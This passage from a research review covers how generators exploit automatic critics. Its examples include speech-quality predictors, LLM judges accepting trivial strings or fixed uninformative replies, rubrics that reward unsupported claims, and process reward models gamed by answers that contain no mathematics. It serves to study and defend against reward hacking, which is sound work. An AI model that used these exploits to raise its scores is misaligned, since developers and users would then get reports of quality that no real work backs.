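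| Weight of PESQ term | PESQ, matched data | PESQ, mismatched data | SI-SDR, matched data | SI-SDR, mismatched data | Listeners' preference (Bradley–Terry strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 19.4 dB | 12.7 dB | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 2.26 | 13.2 dB | 7.9 dB | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 7.7 dB | 3.2 dB | 0.095 |

A version's expected win rate is its strength divided by the sum of its own and its opponent's strengths. The version without PESQ would win 59% of comparisons against the medium-weight version and 85% against the high-weight version. The medium-weight version would beat the high-weight one 80% of the time. A modest PESQ term therefore did little harm, and on the matched recordings the version without the term and the medium-weight version were close. On the mismatched recordings, the win rate of the version without PESQ was about 15 percentage points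 higher.

SEMamba showed the same pattern. Its two versions were close on matched data, but the one without the discriminator gained about 15 points on mismatched data. That version's overall lead was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.03).

On the mismatched recordings, training with the discriminator did not even raise PESQ. SEMamba scored 2.16 with it and 2.21 without it. De Oliveira and colleagues think this is because the discriminator was trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND. It estimated an average PESQ of 1.61 for noisy EARS-WHAM recordings, which actually averaged 1.24, and 1.78 for the versions enhanced by the SEMamba trained without it, which actually averaged 2.21. The estimated difference between the noisy and enhanced recordings was less than a fifth of the true difference. A model trained to imitate PESQ can therefore add its own errors to those of PESQ.

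Researchers often report PESQ together with three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, all of which are calculated partly from PESQ. In these experiments, PESQ accounted for 59% of the variation in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. A system trained on PESQ will therefore usually improve on the composites as well, and this agreement is weak evidence of how the system sounds.

### Learned predictors as the training score

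Systems trained to score well with a model that learned from people's ratings have had mixed results in listening tests. Such a model might seem a safer target than PESQ, because PESQ was never designed for neural speech enhancement.

The most encouraging result came from a text-to-speech system. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025) trained WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that produces speech from text, with the UTMOS predictor's score as the reward. Despite the paper's title, the feedback during training came from this predictor rather than from people. They also penalised increases in the model's original training loss to help it retain what it had already learned.

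UTMOS rose from 2.90 to 3.65, compared with 4.20 for recordings of the human speaker. NISQA, which was not used in training, rose from 3.74 to 4.02. Eleven people compared 20 pairs of clips. They preferred the tuned system in 67% of comparisons and the original in 14%, and found the two about the same in the rest. The listeners heard an earlier version of the tuned system, so their preferences don't apply exactly to the model with those scores. They are still good evidence that training on UTMOS can make speech sound better.

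In a control run, Chen and colleagues trained on the original loss alone, without the UTMOS reward. The UTMOS score still rose to 3.16, while the NISQA score fell to 3.45. About a third of the UTMOS gain therefore might not have depended on the reward. The two scores also gave conflicting evidence about whether the control run had improved the speech, and there was no listening test of that run.

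WaveGrad 2 started well below natural speech on both predictors, so it had a lot of room to improve. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, training against a judge helped most when the generator still had a lot of room to improve.

#### One predictor that helped less than another

In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards on UniSE, a system that cleans speech by generating a sequence of audio tokens. They trained separate copies with a method closely related to GRPO. The reward came from DNSMOS for one copy, UTMOS for another, a speech recogniser's word error rate for a third, and all three for a fourth. Twenty-one people compared pairs of outputs.

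Listeners preferred the copy trained on DNSMOS to the untuned system in only about a third of comparisons, so training had probably made it sound worse. They preferred the copy trained on UTMOS to the untuned system in slightly more than half. Overall, they preferred the copy trained on the combined reward.

Berdoz and colleagues suggest that DNSMOS measures noise suppression, which a system can exaggerate, whereas UTMOS was trained on human ratings and is harder to exploit. But DNSMOS was trained on human ratings too, so that can't be the whole explanation. The difference may lie in what people were rating. DNSMOS was trained on ratings of noisy recordings and the output of noise suppressors, which people usually rated higher when there was less noise. UTMOS was trained largely on ratings of synthetic voices, which have different faults.

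#### Results without listeners

Many studies of reward hacking in audio include no listening test. In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained an enhancement system with DNSMOS as the only reward, and the DNSMOS score rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 in roughly 1,500 steps. They call the increase implausible and attribute it to reward hacking that degraded the audio. They may well be right, given how listeners judged UniSE, but they report no listening test.

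Other metrics can't always settle such a question, because they may disagree. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, used GRPO to train a small enhancement system on a MOS predictor of their own, with no KL penalty. The changes after training were:

| Metric | Needs the clean original? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor used as the reward | No | +0.26 |
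| NISQA | No | +0.34 |
| UTMOS | No | +0.02 |
| DNSMOS | No | −0.08 |
| PESQ | Yes | −0.23 |
| SI-SDR | Yes | −6.1 dB |

A developer who checked only NISQA would have concluded that the system had improved. The metrics that compare the output with the clean recording indicate that it got worse, and because they use more information, the evidence for reward hacking is stronger. However, people don't always mind a waveform change that causes a 6 dB drop, and nobody listened to these recordings. In the same study, predictors differed widely in how often an attacker could raise their scores without improving the audio, so some are riskier as rewards than others.

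Asonitis and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of predictor in modern text-to-speech, as both an evaluator and a reward. As Alavi and Williamson summarise the result, the optimised score rose while scores from an independent panel fell. They don't say whether the panel consisted of automatic measures or human raters, so the result can't be counted as a listening test.

These predictors are of little use for improving the best current voices. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) scored several synthetic voices and natural recordings with a range of automatic metrics. On one version of DNSMOS, a synthetic voice averaged 4.2 and the human recordings 3.6. The paper concludes that such predictors reward smooth, low-noise audio over realism. Some listeners might also prefer a clean synthetic voice to a noisy recording of a person, but a developer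 who wants speech to sound more human would gain nothing by raising this score further. WaveGrad 2, by contrast, started in a range where higher scores still meant more natural speech.

### Music: better ratings, then less variety

Musical quality is even harder to define than speech quality because tastes differ, but a learned score improved one music generator. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) started with a small model that writes piano music as a list of notes. Software turned each piece into audio, and Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a neural network trained on people's ratings of ten-second clips, predicted how much listeners would enjoy it. This prediction was the reward in 200 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty.

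Fourteen people recruited from a university computer science department rated short excerpts from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. The trained model's excerpts scored about 1.22 points higher on average (p = 0.002). The analysis accounted for differences between listeners and between the prompts used to start each piece.

The trained model wrote more notes and chords, left fewer beats empty, and used a wider range of pitch and loudness. Jonason and colleagues think these changes could explain the better ratings. The original model sometimes produced very sparse music or none at all, and the researchers excluded the ratings for four silent pieces. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from removing obvious failures, which an imperfect critic can do well. The predictor gave silence an enjoyment score of 3.24, less than half the score it gave most recordings of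 real pianists.

But the scores soon stopped being a reliable measure of quality. Even after this light training, the model's pieces often scored higher than recordings by well-known pianists such as Oscar Peterson. The researchers took this as a limit of the predictor rather than evidence that their small model had surpassed the pianists.

They then trained for 1,000 steps instead of 200, once with the KL penalty and once without it. The predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. When the researchers averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces, the result was diffuse after the shorter training but showed distinct patterns after the longer training, because the model kept using the same notes at the same moments. The critic scores each excerpt separately, so its scores don't reflect how similar the excerpts are to each other.

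The experiment is good evidence that a learned score can help up to a point and that too much optimisation destroys variety. But listeners rated only the lightly trained model, so it doesn't show whether a single excerpt from the heavily trained models would have sounded worse. A listening test that presents excerpts one by one could also miss the loss of variety, as the critic did.

Scores for whole collections of music can capture variety but have problems of their own. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) trained a text-to-music model separately on 20 rewards. Many of them used the Fréchet audio distance, in which a neural network converts each piece into a list of numbers and a fixed formula compares the average and spread of the generated set with those of a reference set. A model trained on a reward built from example sets, with no human ratings, won about 61% of listeners'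 votes against the original model.

One of the other rewards measured how close the generated music was to a set of descriptions written by a language model, using a network that represents text and audio in the same way. After training, the generator scored higher than the original on that reward in 99.8% of 1,000 comparisons between random sets of 40 pieces. When the same network was used to measure distance to real recordings instead, the tuned generator came closer than the original in only 1.3% of comparisons using one reference collection and in none using another. Yet a separate predictor, trained on 63 people's ratings of generated music, gave the tuned generator the higher score 65% of the time. These metrics can't all be good guides to quality, and only listeners could determine which ones are.

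### Small panels

All five of the speech and piano studies that tested their systems on people used small panels:

| Study | Automatic score used in training | Listeners | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Oliveira and colleagues (2024) | PESQ (fixed algorithm) | 10 | 500 ratings |
| de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) | PESQ, or a learned imitation of it, among other losses | 12 | 576 comparisons |
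| Chen and colleagues | UTMOS (learned) | 11 | 20 pairs of clips |
| Berdoz and colleagues | DNSMOS, UTMOS (both learned) and word error rate | 21 | About 210 comparisons |
| Jonason and colleagues | Audiobox Aesthetics (learned) | 14 | 399 ratings |

In some tests, the listeners were also unrepresentative because they were audio experts or computer scientists. Experts notice artefacts that the public might ignore, and a university department is a narrow sample of musical taste.

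Dividing a small number of judgements among many systems makes each result less certain. The 210 comparisons of UniSE outputs covered ten pairings of systems, an average of 21 per pairing. If the DNSMOS copy won 7 of 21 comparisons with the untuned system, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 55%. Its last place overall is more certain, because it also lost every comparison with two of the other copies. The copy trained on word error rate ranked second overall but lost 60% of its comparisons with the untuned system, which ranked fourth. Such inconsistencies are common when each pairing has so few comparisons.

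Listeners also disagree with one another. At Meta, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, collected ratings of how human thousands of synthetic conversations sounded, with an average of 6.8 raters for each. They divided the raters of each conversation randomly into two groups, and the groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.53. A standard formula relates this correlation to the number of raters $k$:

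$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, about 0.25 for these data. The average scores from two panels of ten would then correlate at about 0.77 on individual clips, and reaching 0.9 would take panels of about 27. Comparisons between whole systems are more reliable if they average over enough clips. A predictor trained on the same ratings to give a score directly had a correlation of only 0.22 with people's ratings of new conversations, so replacing a small panel with an automatic score would not solve the problem.

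A few listeners are enough to detect a large fault, such as the PESQetarian's high-pitched artefacts, but detecting a small preference takes many more comparisons. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a test needs about 190 independent comparisons if people truly prefer one system 60% of the time, and about 780 if they prefer it 55% of the time. The 2026 PESQ study had 576 comparisons across four pairings of systems on two sets of recordings, or about 72 for each combination. It found two versions close on matched data, but listeners could still have had a modest preference that the test was too small to detect.

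## Direct tests of how easily a critic can be misled

A listening test can show that a critic was easy to exploit, but usually only after a developer has trained a generator against it. In a direct test, the researcher keeps the critic fixed, searches for changes to a text or recording that raise the score, and uses independent measures to check whether quality rose too. A developer can run the same search on several critics and compare them before training anything.

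The search may be a poor substitute for a generator in training, because it can find flaws that no generator would reach and miss flaws that a generator would find within a few steps.

### Four speech predictors under the same attack

Developers tend to pick a MOS predictor because it agrees well with listeners in published tests, because earlier papers used it, or because it comes with their software. Alavi and Williamson point out that none of these reasons concerns how much a system can raise its score without improving the audio. Earlier attacks on predictors didn't help developers choose one, because the attacks allowed changes of different sizes and counted success in different ways.

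Alavi and Williamson tested four common predictors with the same attack. A neural codec, which compresses sound into numbers and rebuilds it, first encodes a speech recording in 128 channels. A small network, the attacker, then sets a shift for each channel and applies it to the whole recording, with the overall size of the shift fixed in advance. The codec turns the result back into sound, the predictor scores it, and GRPO reinforces the shifts that scored best. The attacker receives only the scores, as a generator does in reinforcement learning.

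An altered recording counts as a hack if its score rises by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure gets worse by more than a set margin. These measures cover intelligibility, the match to the original waveform, the similarity of the speech content, and speech recogniser errors. The success rate is the share of 500 test recordings that the attacker turns into hacks.

#### Two errors in measuring success

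The codec changes a recording slightly even when the attacker does nothing, and this shifts the predictors' scores. NISQA's average score rises by 0.14 points and SSL-MOS's falls by 0.10. Comparing the attacked recording with the original would therefore attribute the codec's effect to the attack, so Alavi and Williamson compare it with a copy that has gone through the codec without being attacked. This correction made the largest difference for a retrained version of SSL-MOS, whose score rose by 0.95 points from the codec alone, more than three times the threshold for a hack. The correction lowered the attack's success rate on that model from 31% to 8%.

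The correction lowered DNSMOS's rate from 18% to 14% but raised NISQA's from 84% to 90%, even though the codec had increased NISQA's scores on average. This is probably because the codec's effect varies between recordings, lifting some failed attacks over the threshold and dropping some successful ones below it. As a result, the uncorrected rate is too high when most attacks fail, as with DNSMOS, and too low when most succeed, as with NISQA.

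The other error is to train one attacker and treat its success rate as a property of the predictor. Against one fixed predictor, attackers that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 0% to 38%. A researcher who trained only the worst of them would have concluded that the predictor could not be misled. Alavi and Williamson therefore train five attackers per predictor and report both the highest and the average rate. The highest rate is still only a lower limit on what a better search could achieve.

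| Predictor | Mean success rate | Highest of five attackers | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90% | 92% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21% | 25% | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 14% | 20% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6% | 8% | 0.14 |

NISQA is clearly weak, since all five of its attackers succeeded on at least 88% of recordings. The order of the other three critics is less certain. UTMOS's score rose slightly more than DNSMOS's on average, but fewer of its recordings met both conditions for a hack, so a different threshold might have reversed their order.

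#### How far the ranking can be trusted

Successful attacks on SSL-MOS reduced the match to the original waveform by only about 1 dB, and the scores from UTMOS and DNSMOS hardly changed. A hack in this benchmark is therefore a rise in score without a rise in quality, and the speech may sound almost the same as before. Alavi and Williamson did not run a listening test, and two of their independent measures are also neural networks.

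The rates also apply to only one family of attacks. When the researchers used SSL-MOS's own gradients to alter the waveform directly, they succeeded on nearly every recording, but they warn against comparing rates between the two kinds of attack.

Their enhancement system hacked SSL-MOS in the training experiment described earlier, so a success rate of 21% was evidently not low enough to make it a safe training target. They did not train systems against the other three predictors, so the study doesn't show whether training on NISQA would have done more damage than training on UTMOS. In the listening test by Berdoz and colleagues, training on UTMOS went better than training on DNSMOS, which fits the ranking but is only a single comparison.

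### Why UTMOS can look both robust and weak

Attacks on UTMOS had the lowest success rate in that benchmark. Four months earlier, Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion about the model. They took 30 clean recordings that UTMOS scored between 4 and 5, then used its gradients to change each recording as much as possible while keeping its score steady. They did this to the raw waveform, to a spectrogram that a second network turned back into sound, and inside the same codec that Alavi and Williamson used. All three approaches produced badly degraded speech that scored close to the original.

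In the waveform version, the first step of the search buried the speech in white noise, and UTMOS's score correctly collapsed. Over the following steps, the search made fine adjustments to the noise, and the score climbed back while PESQ stayed low. UTMOS failed on noise that the search had fitted to its errors, but it does detect ordinary noise. Random noise lowered its average score from 4.30 to 2.51 and listeners' ratings from 4.46 to 2.01.

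Huang and Toda judged the degraded recordings by PESQ and by their own listening. Their formal listening test, with 14 listeners, covered the opposite attack, which tries to lower the predicted score without harming the speech. That attack never fully succeeded, because listeners rated every altered version below the original. Their ratings correlated with PESQ at 0.90 across samples, which supports using PESQ in place of listeners, although the speech in this test was less severely damaged than the degraded recordings.

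| | Alavi and Williamson | Huang and Toda |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Speech from a collection of synthetic voices | Clean recordings of people, already scoring 4 to 5 |
| Aim | Raise the score | Hold the score while changing the speech |
| Information used | Scores only | The predictor's gradients |
| Size of change | Small and fixed | Unlimited |
| Outcome for UTMOS | 6% success | Severe damage at almost the same score |

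The results are compatible because the studies counted different things. If Huang and Toda ruined a recording without changing its score, it would count as a failed attack under Alavi and Williamson's rule, which requires the score to rise by more than 0.3 points. Both studies look for growth in the critic's error, $r - r^*$ in the theory section's notation. Alavi and Williamson look for cases where $r$ rises without better quality, while Huang and Toda look for cases where $r^*$ falls and $r$ stays the same.

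Alavi and Williamson argue that their version of the test is the relevant one for training, because a generator gains reward only when the score rises. This is right for a system that already produces clean speech, which would gain nothing by degrading it. But a system whose speech scores 3 would gain from any output that scores 4.3, and Huang and Toda showed that some very bad recordings score that high. The low success rate in the later study suggests that small changes made without gradients rarely lead to such recordings. A developer who puts UTMOS directly into a training loss has less reason to be reassured, because the gradient is then available.

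Huang and Toda conclude that UTMOS may be particularly unreliable as a reward, though still usable for evaluating systems not optimised against it. They attacked no other predictor, so they can't show that UTMOS is worse than the alternatives. The later benchmark suggests that it is better than at least one of them.

### Text judges and empty answers

Researchers can test a judge of text with replies that plainly deserve no credit. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one fixed, uninformative reply to all 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, on which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with a baseline's. The reply won 86.5% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best verified model on the leaderboard at the time had won 57.5%. They had developed the reply on other questions, so its success did not depend on knowing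 the benchmark's questions.

Fixed replies that praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. A developer who had tried only such obvious tricks would have concluded that the judge was robust. The benchmark's rankings of real models also correlated strongly with people's votes, so comparing the two would not have revealed the flaw.

Another way to test a judge is to damage good answers and see how far the score falls. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) did this with one model's answers. Changing an important fact in each answer reduced the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. Training a generator against that judge would have rewarded politeness much more than factual accuracy.

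Newer judges have the same problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed it when a training run collapsed and the generator began to produce a few words with no solution in them. The judge marked these responses as correct, even though it had been given the right answer and only had to compare each response with it. The researchers then tested ten trivial strings on a dozen judges, using questions from five collections. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the strings 67% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%.

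Having a judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was not a dependable defence. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances from 67% to 51% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Newer judges may do better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested a 2026 Qwen model on 14 strings of this type, and the model accepted essentially only one.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported claims

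A rubric can have exploitable flaws even if the judge applies it faithfully. Qin and colleagues tested for this with ImpossibleRubrics, their set of 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. An honest answer has to admit that the conclusion is unsupported. A language model writes a rubric for each task without being told about this problem. A second model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, and a judge scores that answer and an honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer makes a prohibited claim, according to another model, and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

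In one task, the documents reported no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the answer had to give a single probability that it does. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The designed answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues compared eleven models as rubric writers. On 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics were exploited, depending on the model, and the strongest models generally did best. On 45 harder tasks, between 36% and 98% were exploited, but the researchers had selected these tasks because earlier rubrics had failed on them. A generic rubric that required only a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. The researchers suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria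 exactly which unsupported claim to make.

When the rubrics were written from each task's list of permitted and prohibited claims, none of the 45 failed. This shows that the tasks can be graded more faithfully, although the same lists also determined what counted as a violation. Adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of evidence helped three models somewhat; one model's failure rate fell from 67% to 49%.

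As with the speech attackers, a single attempt is a poor measure of a rubric writer. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of them some rubrics failed while others held. The results also depend on the checking model (see the section on stronger judges), so the percentages are better for comparing rubric writers than for estimating how often rubrics fail in use.

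The rubrics did much better when no one was trying to exploit them. For 18 of the hard tasks, an ordinary model wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the rubric was used to select the best. Five of the tasks had no honest answer to choose, but the rubric picked an honest one in all of the other 13. Choosing among five answers is very light selection, but the contrast shows how much a rubric's failure rate depends on how hard one searches for answers that fool it.

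### Flaws that training finds and flaws it misses

Since a generator can exploit only what it produces, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicts the first exploit from the generator's usual output as well as the judge's errors. If a generator writes $N$ answers per training step, produces a given pattern with probability $p$, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern at a rate of FPR, then the pattern earns on average

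$$N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

rewards per step, which the researchers call its exposure. Suppose a judge accepts one empty pattern 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the first earns about 0.2 rewards if the generator writes it once in a thousand answers, and the second earns about 3 if it appears in 2% of them. A direct test of the judge would identify the first as the worse flaw, but training would probably exploit the second.

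The researchers checked this in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Such patterns appeared only 19 times in 174,760 answers from the untrained generator, so in most runs the researchers planted 14 patterns in its earlier fine-tuning data at different rates. Twelve runs led to exploitation. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all twelve, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, and none took hold on easy problems, where an undeserved reward stands out less from the rest of the group. Because most runs used planted patterns, the experiment tests the formula well but is weak evidence of how often exploitation happens naturally.

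A critic can also pass a direct test but fail in training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They used gradients to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. On new problems, the added text raised the average score from a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters from 0.31 to 0.92, but slightly lowered the average score from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

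The researchers then trained a small generator against each critic with GRPO. With the Qwen critic, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The generator had learned to write a single opening sentence and no mathematics. This critic looks for mistakes and takes the score of the worst step, so an answer that makes no claims loses no points. The search had missed this because it could only add text to flawed solutions, whereas the generator could leave the solution out. With the Skywork critic, accuracy never passed 4%. The problems were far too hard for this generator, so it had almost no chance of real improvement.

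### Does accuracy on ordinary data predict resistance?

Most of the evidence suggests that a critic's accuracy on familiar data predicts little about how easily it can be misled. Alavi and Williamson found that their ranking of speech predictors could not be inferred from that accuracy. UTMOS and SSL-MOS were trained on the same collection of rated speech, and both rank the synthesis systems in it almost as listeners do, with correlations above 0.9. Yet the attack succeeded more than three times as often on SSL-MOS as on UTMOS.

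For text judges, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on a standard test of answer checking as well as the response to trivial strings:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Trivial strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 95.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% |
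| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 80.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 67.7% | 9.7% |

Across the ten judges in this table, the rank correlation between accuracy and resistance is about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM differ by less than one point in accuracy but by a factor of 60 in false acceptances.

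Accuracy did no better at predicting whether a judge would be exploited in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, generators exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three, although each pair of runs began with the same generator. Liu and colleagues had found that agreement on existing answers was a similarly poor predictor.

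Wang found a stronger relationship. Before training, Wang measured how well each judge's scores separated the generator's right answers from its wrong ones. Judges that did this better were later fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and generator. Within a family of models, the larger judge was also fooled less. But judges with modest differences in separation could differ greatly in how much they were fooled. On a scale of separation where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83. Training moved their false-positive rates 37%, 67% and 85% of the way from their initial values to 100%.

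The type of exploit probably explains why accuracy was informative for Wang and not in the other experiments. Wang's generators fooled the judges with fluent solutions that contained a mistake, and the initial test contained many of these. Empty replies and finely adjusted noise hardly ever occur in ordinary test data, so a critic can be almost perfect on that data and still reward them. Accuracy is a useful guide to training only when the test includes the kinds of output optimisation will produce, and a developer often doesn't know which kinds those are until a search or training run finds them.

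## Synthetic data pipelines and developers' own reports

In a synthetic data pipeline, one model writes the data, a critic rejects part of it, and the developer trains a model on the rest. The critic can become a target even though such a pipeline needs no reinforcement learning and its developers usually think of the critic as quality control.

### From prompts to training data

*BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that produced 540 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text in ten Indian languages.

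1. The developers built prompts from web documents, descriptions of imaginary people, solved mathematics problems and Wikipedia topics, and asked for textbook sections, blog posts, stories and other formats.
2. Several language models wrote the texts. Human annotators had compared the models beforehand to find which ones wrote each language best.
3. A series of filters examined every text. Some checked its language, length and repetition, another estimated its fluency, and a quality classifier labelled it high or low.
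4. The developers set a cutoff for each filter and discarded whatever failed, which was between 1% and 5% of the text, depending on how they had generated it.
5. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the remaining text to compare it with ordinary web data. The results were similar overall.

Existing models generated the data in this pipeline. In others, the newly trained model generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

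The quality classifier learned from about 384,000 examples labelled by Gemini 1.5 Flash and reached 98.9% accuracy on test examples. The test labels probably came from Gemini too. If so, this figure measures agreement with Gemini, not with readers, and the classifier would be marked correct for repeating Gemini's consistent mistakes.

### Optimisation without reinforcement learning

Whenever developers use the critic's results to make a choice, they optimise slightly for the critic's score. A developer who tries ten versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the highest pass rate is running best-of-10 on prompts. Manoj and colleagues, for example, used the discard rate to decide whether to write their instructions in English or in the target language. For Gujarati, the filters discarded 16% of the output with English instructions and 24% with Gujarati ones. The developers chose English for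 the whole corpus, although instructions in the target language did as well or slightly better for Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. A lower discard rate may mean that the text is better, or only that it has fewer of the faults the filters can detect.

In a hypothetical example, a generator writes one output for each of 10,000 prompts, and 30% of the outputs are good. The critic accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The developer retrains the generator on the accepted outputs. The new generator writes no more good outputs than before, but its bad ones are more persuasive, and the critic now accepts 80% of them.

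| Situation | Good outputs kept | Bad outputs kept | Pass rate | Good share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2,700 | 2,100 | 48% | 56% |
| After retraining | 2,700 | 5,600 | 83% | 33% |
| First round, with up to five attempts per prompt | 3,000 | 5,824 | 88% | 34% |

In the first round, the filter raises the share of good data from 30% to 56%. After retraining, it raises that share only to 33%, so it barely improves the data, even though the pass rate has risen by 35 points. Retraining can have this effect because the 2,100 bad outputs in the first training set are the ones that fooled the critic. Zhou's self-play experiment on mathematics showed the same pattern.

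The last row of the table involves no retraining. It assumes that the generator always succeeds on 30% of the prompts and always fails on the rest, and that the developer tries again whenever the critic rejects an output. If the critic's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts a bad output within five attempts at a failing prompt is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Retrying doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are good if every attempt has the same 30% chance of being good. That share is then 56%, however many attempts are made. Retrying lowers the share when the failures are concentrated in hard prompts, which is probably more common.

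With a fixed cutoff, a developer can at least see the pass rate rise. If the developer instead keeps the top half of each batch, the pass rate stays at 50%, and only the score needed to reach the top half goes up.

### Quality classifiers for web text

Developers filter ordinary web text in a similar way before pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They collect a small set of trusted documents, train a classifier to distinguish it from the web, and keep the web pages that the classifier finds most similar to the trusted set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined whether this works for the reason people assume. An ideal classifier gives document $x$ the score

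$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of finding the document in that collection. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A document therefore ranks highly if it is much rarer on the web than in the trusted set, even if it is not very typical of the trusted set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on data filtered with increasing strictness. As the filtering became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But for most trusted sets, the models predicted the trusted documents better at first, then worse. For two of the sets, the strictest filters made models predict the trusted documents less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. The gains in accuracy therefore did not come from making the training data more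 like the trusted data. The researchers conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing bad text.

They also tested whether the classifier's ranking measures quality more generally. They reasoned that a model trained on clean documents should predict even messy documents better than a model trained on the messy ones, because clean data is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they created messy data by shuffling the words of some documents, but it did not hold for the classifier's ranking. In one comparison, models trained on middle-ranked documents predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did.

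One classifier learned to give higher scores to shorter documents because its trusted set, OpenOrca, is a collection of instructions and model-written answers that are shorter than typical web pages. Changing the selection of OpenOrca documents did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also trained the classifier on shorter web documents.

The filters still improved answers to test questions, although part of the gain may have come from selecting pages on the same subjects as the tests. Filtering existing web pages is also a mild form of optimisation, because few of the pages were written to score well on the classifier. Retraining a generator on text that passed the same filter would push it more strongly towards short documents.

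### Filters tested with planted faults

A pipeline's own records don't show how many bad samples got through. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore planted faults in about 20% of a set of synthetic question-and-answer pairs. Each pair came from a passage in a contract, a medical abstract or a Wikipedia article. One of two critics checked the answer's claims against that passage. The other scored the answer's general quality without seeing the passage, as many reward models do.

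The two critics rejected largely different samples. Both rejected only 23% to 32% of the samples that at least one rejected. With the largest generator (8 billion parameters), the faithfulness critic alone rejected 8.5% of the data, the quality critic alone rejected 36.6%, and both rejected 17.8%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a pipeline needs both critics. The low overlap shows that they respond to different things, but some of the disagreement comes from the quality critic's errors. On a separate set of dialogues with known labels, it accepted only 14% to 45% of the faithful replies, depending on the size of the judge. Some faults also escaped both critics. For the two larger generators, the critics caught 82% to 90% of the answers that contradicted the source or belonged to the wrong subject, but only 24% to 42% of the samples with badly written instructions.

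The researchers also tried to rescue rejected samples. A model diagnosed what had gone wrong, changed the settings or the text, and resubmitted the sample to the same critics. With the 8-billion-parameter generator, this recovered 73% of the rejected samples, compared with 35% for generating new answers. But more accepted data did not lead to a better model. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each version of the data and measured how closely its answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.573 with unfiltered data, 0.576 with filtered data and 0.559 when the data included rescued samples.

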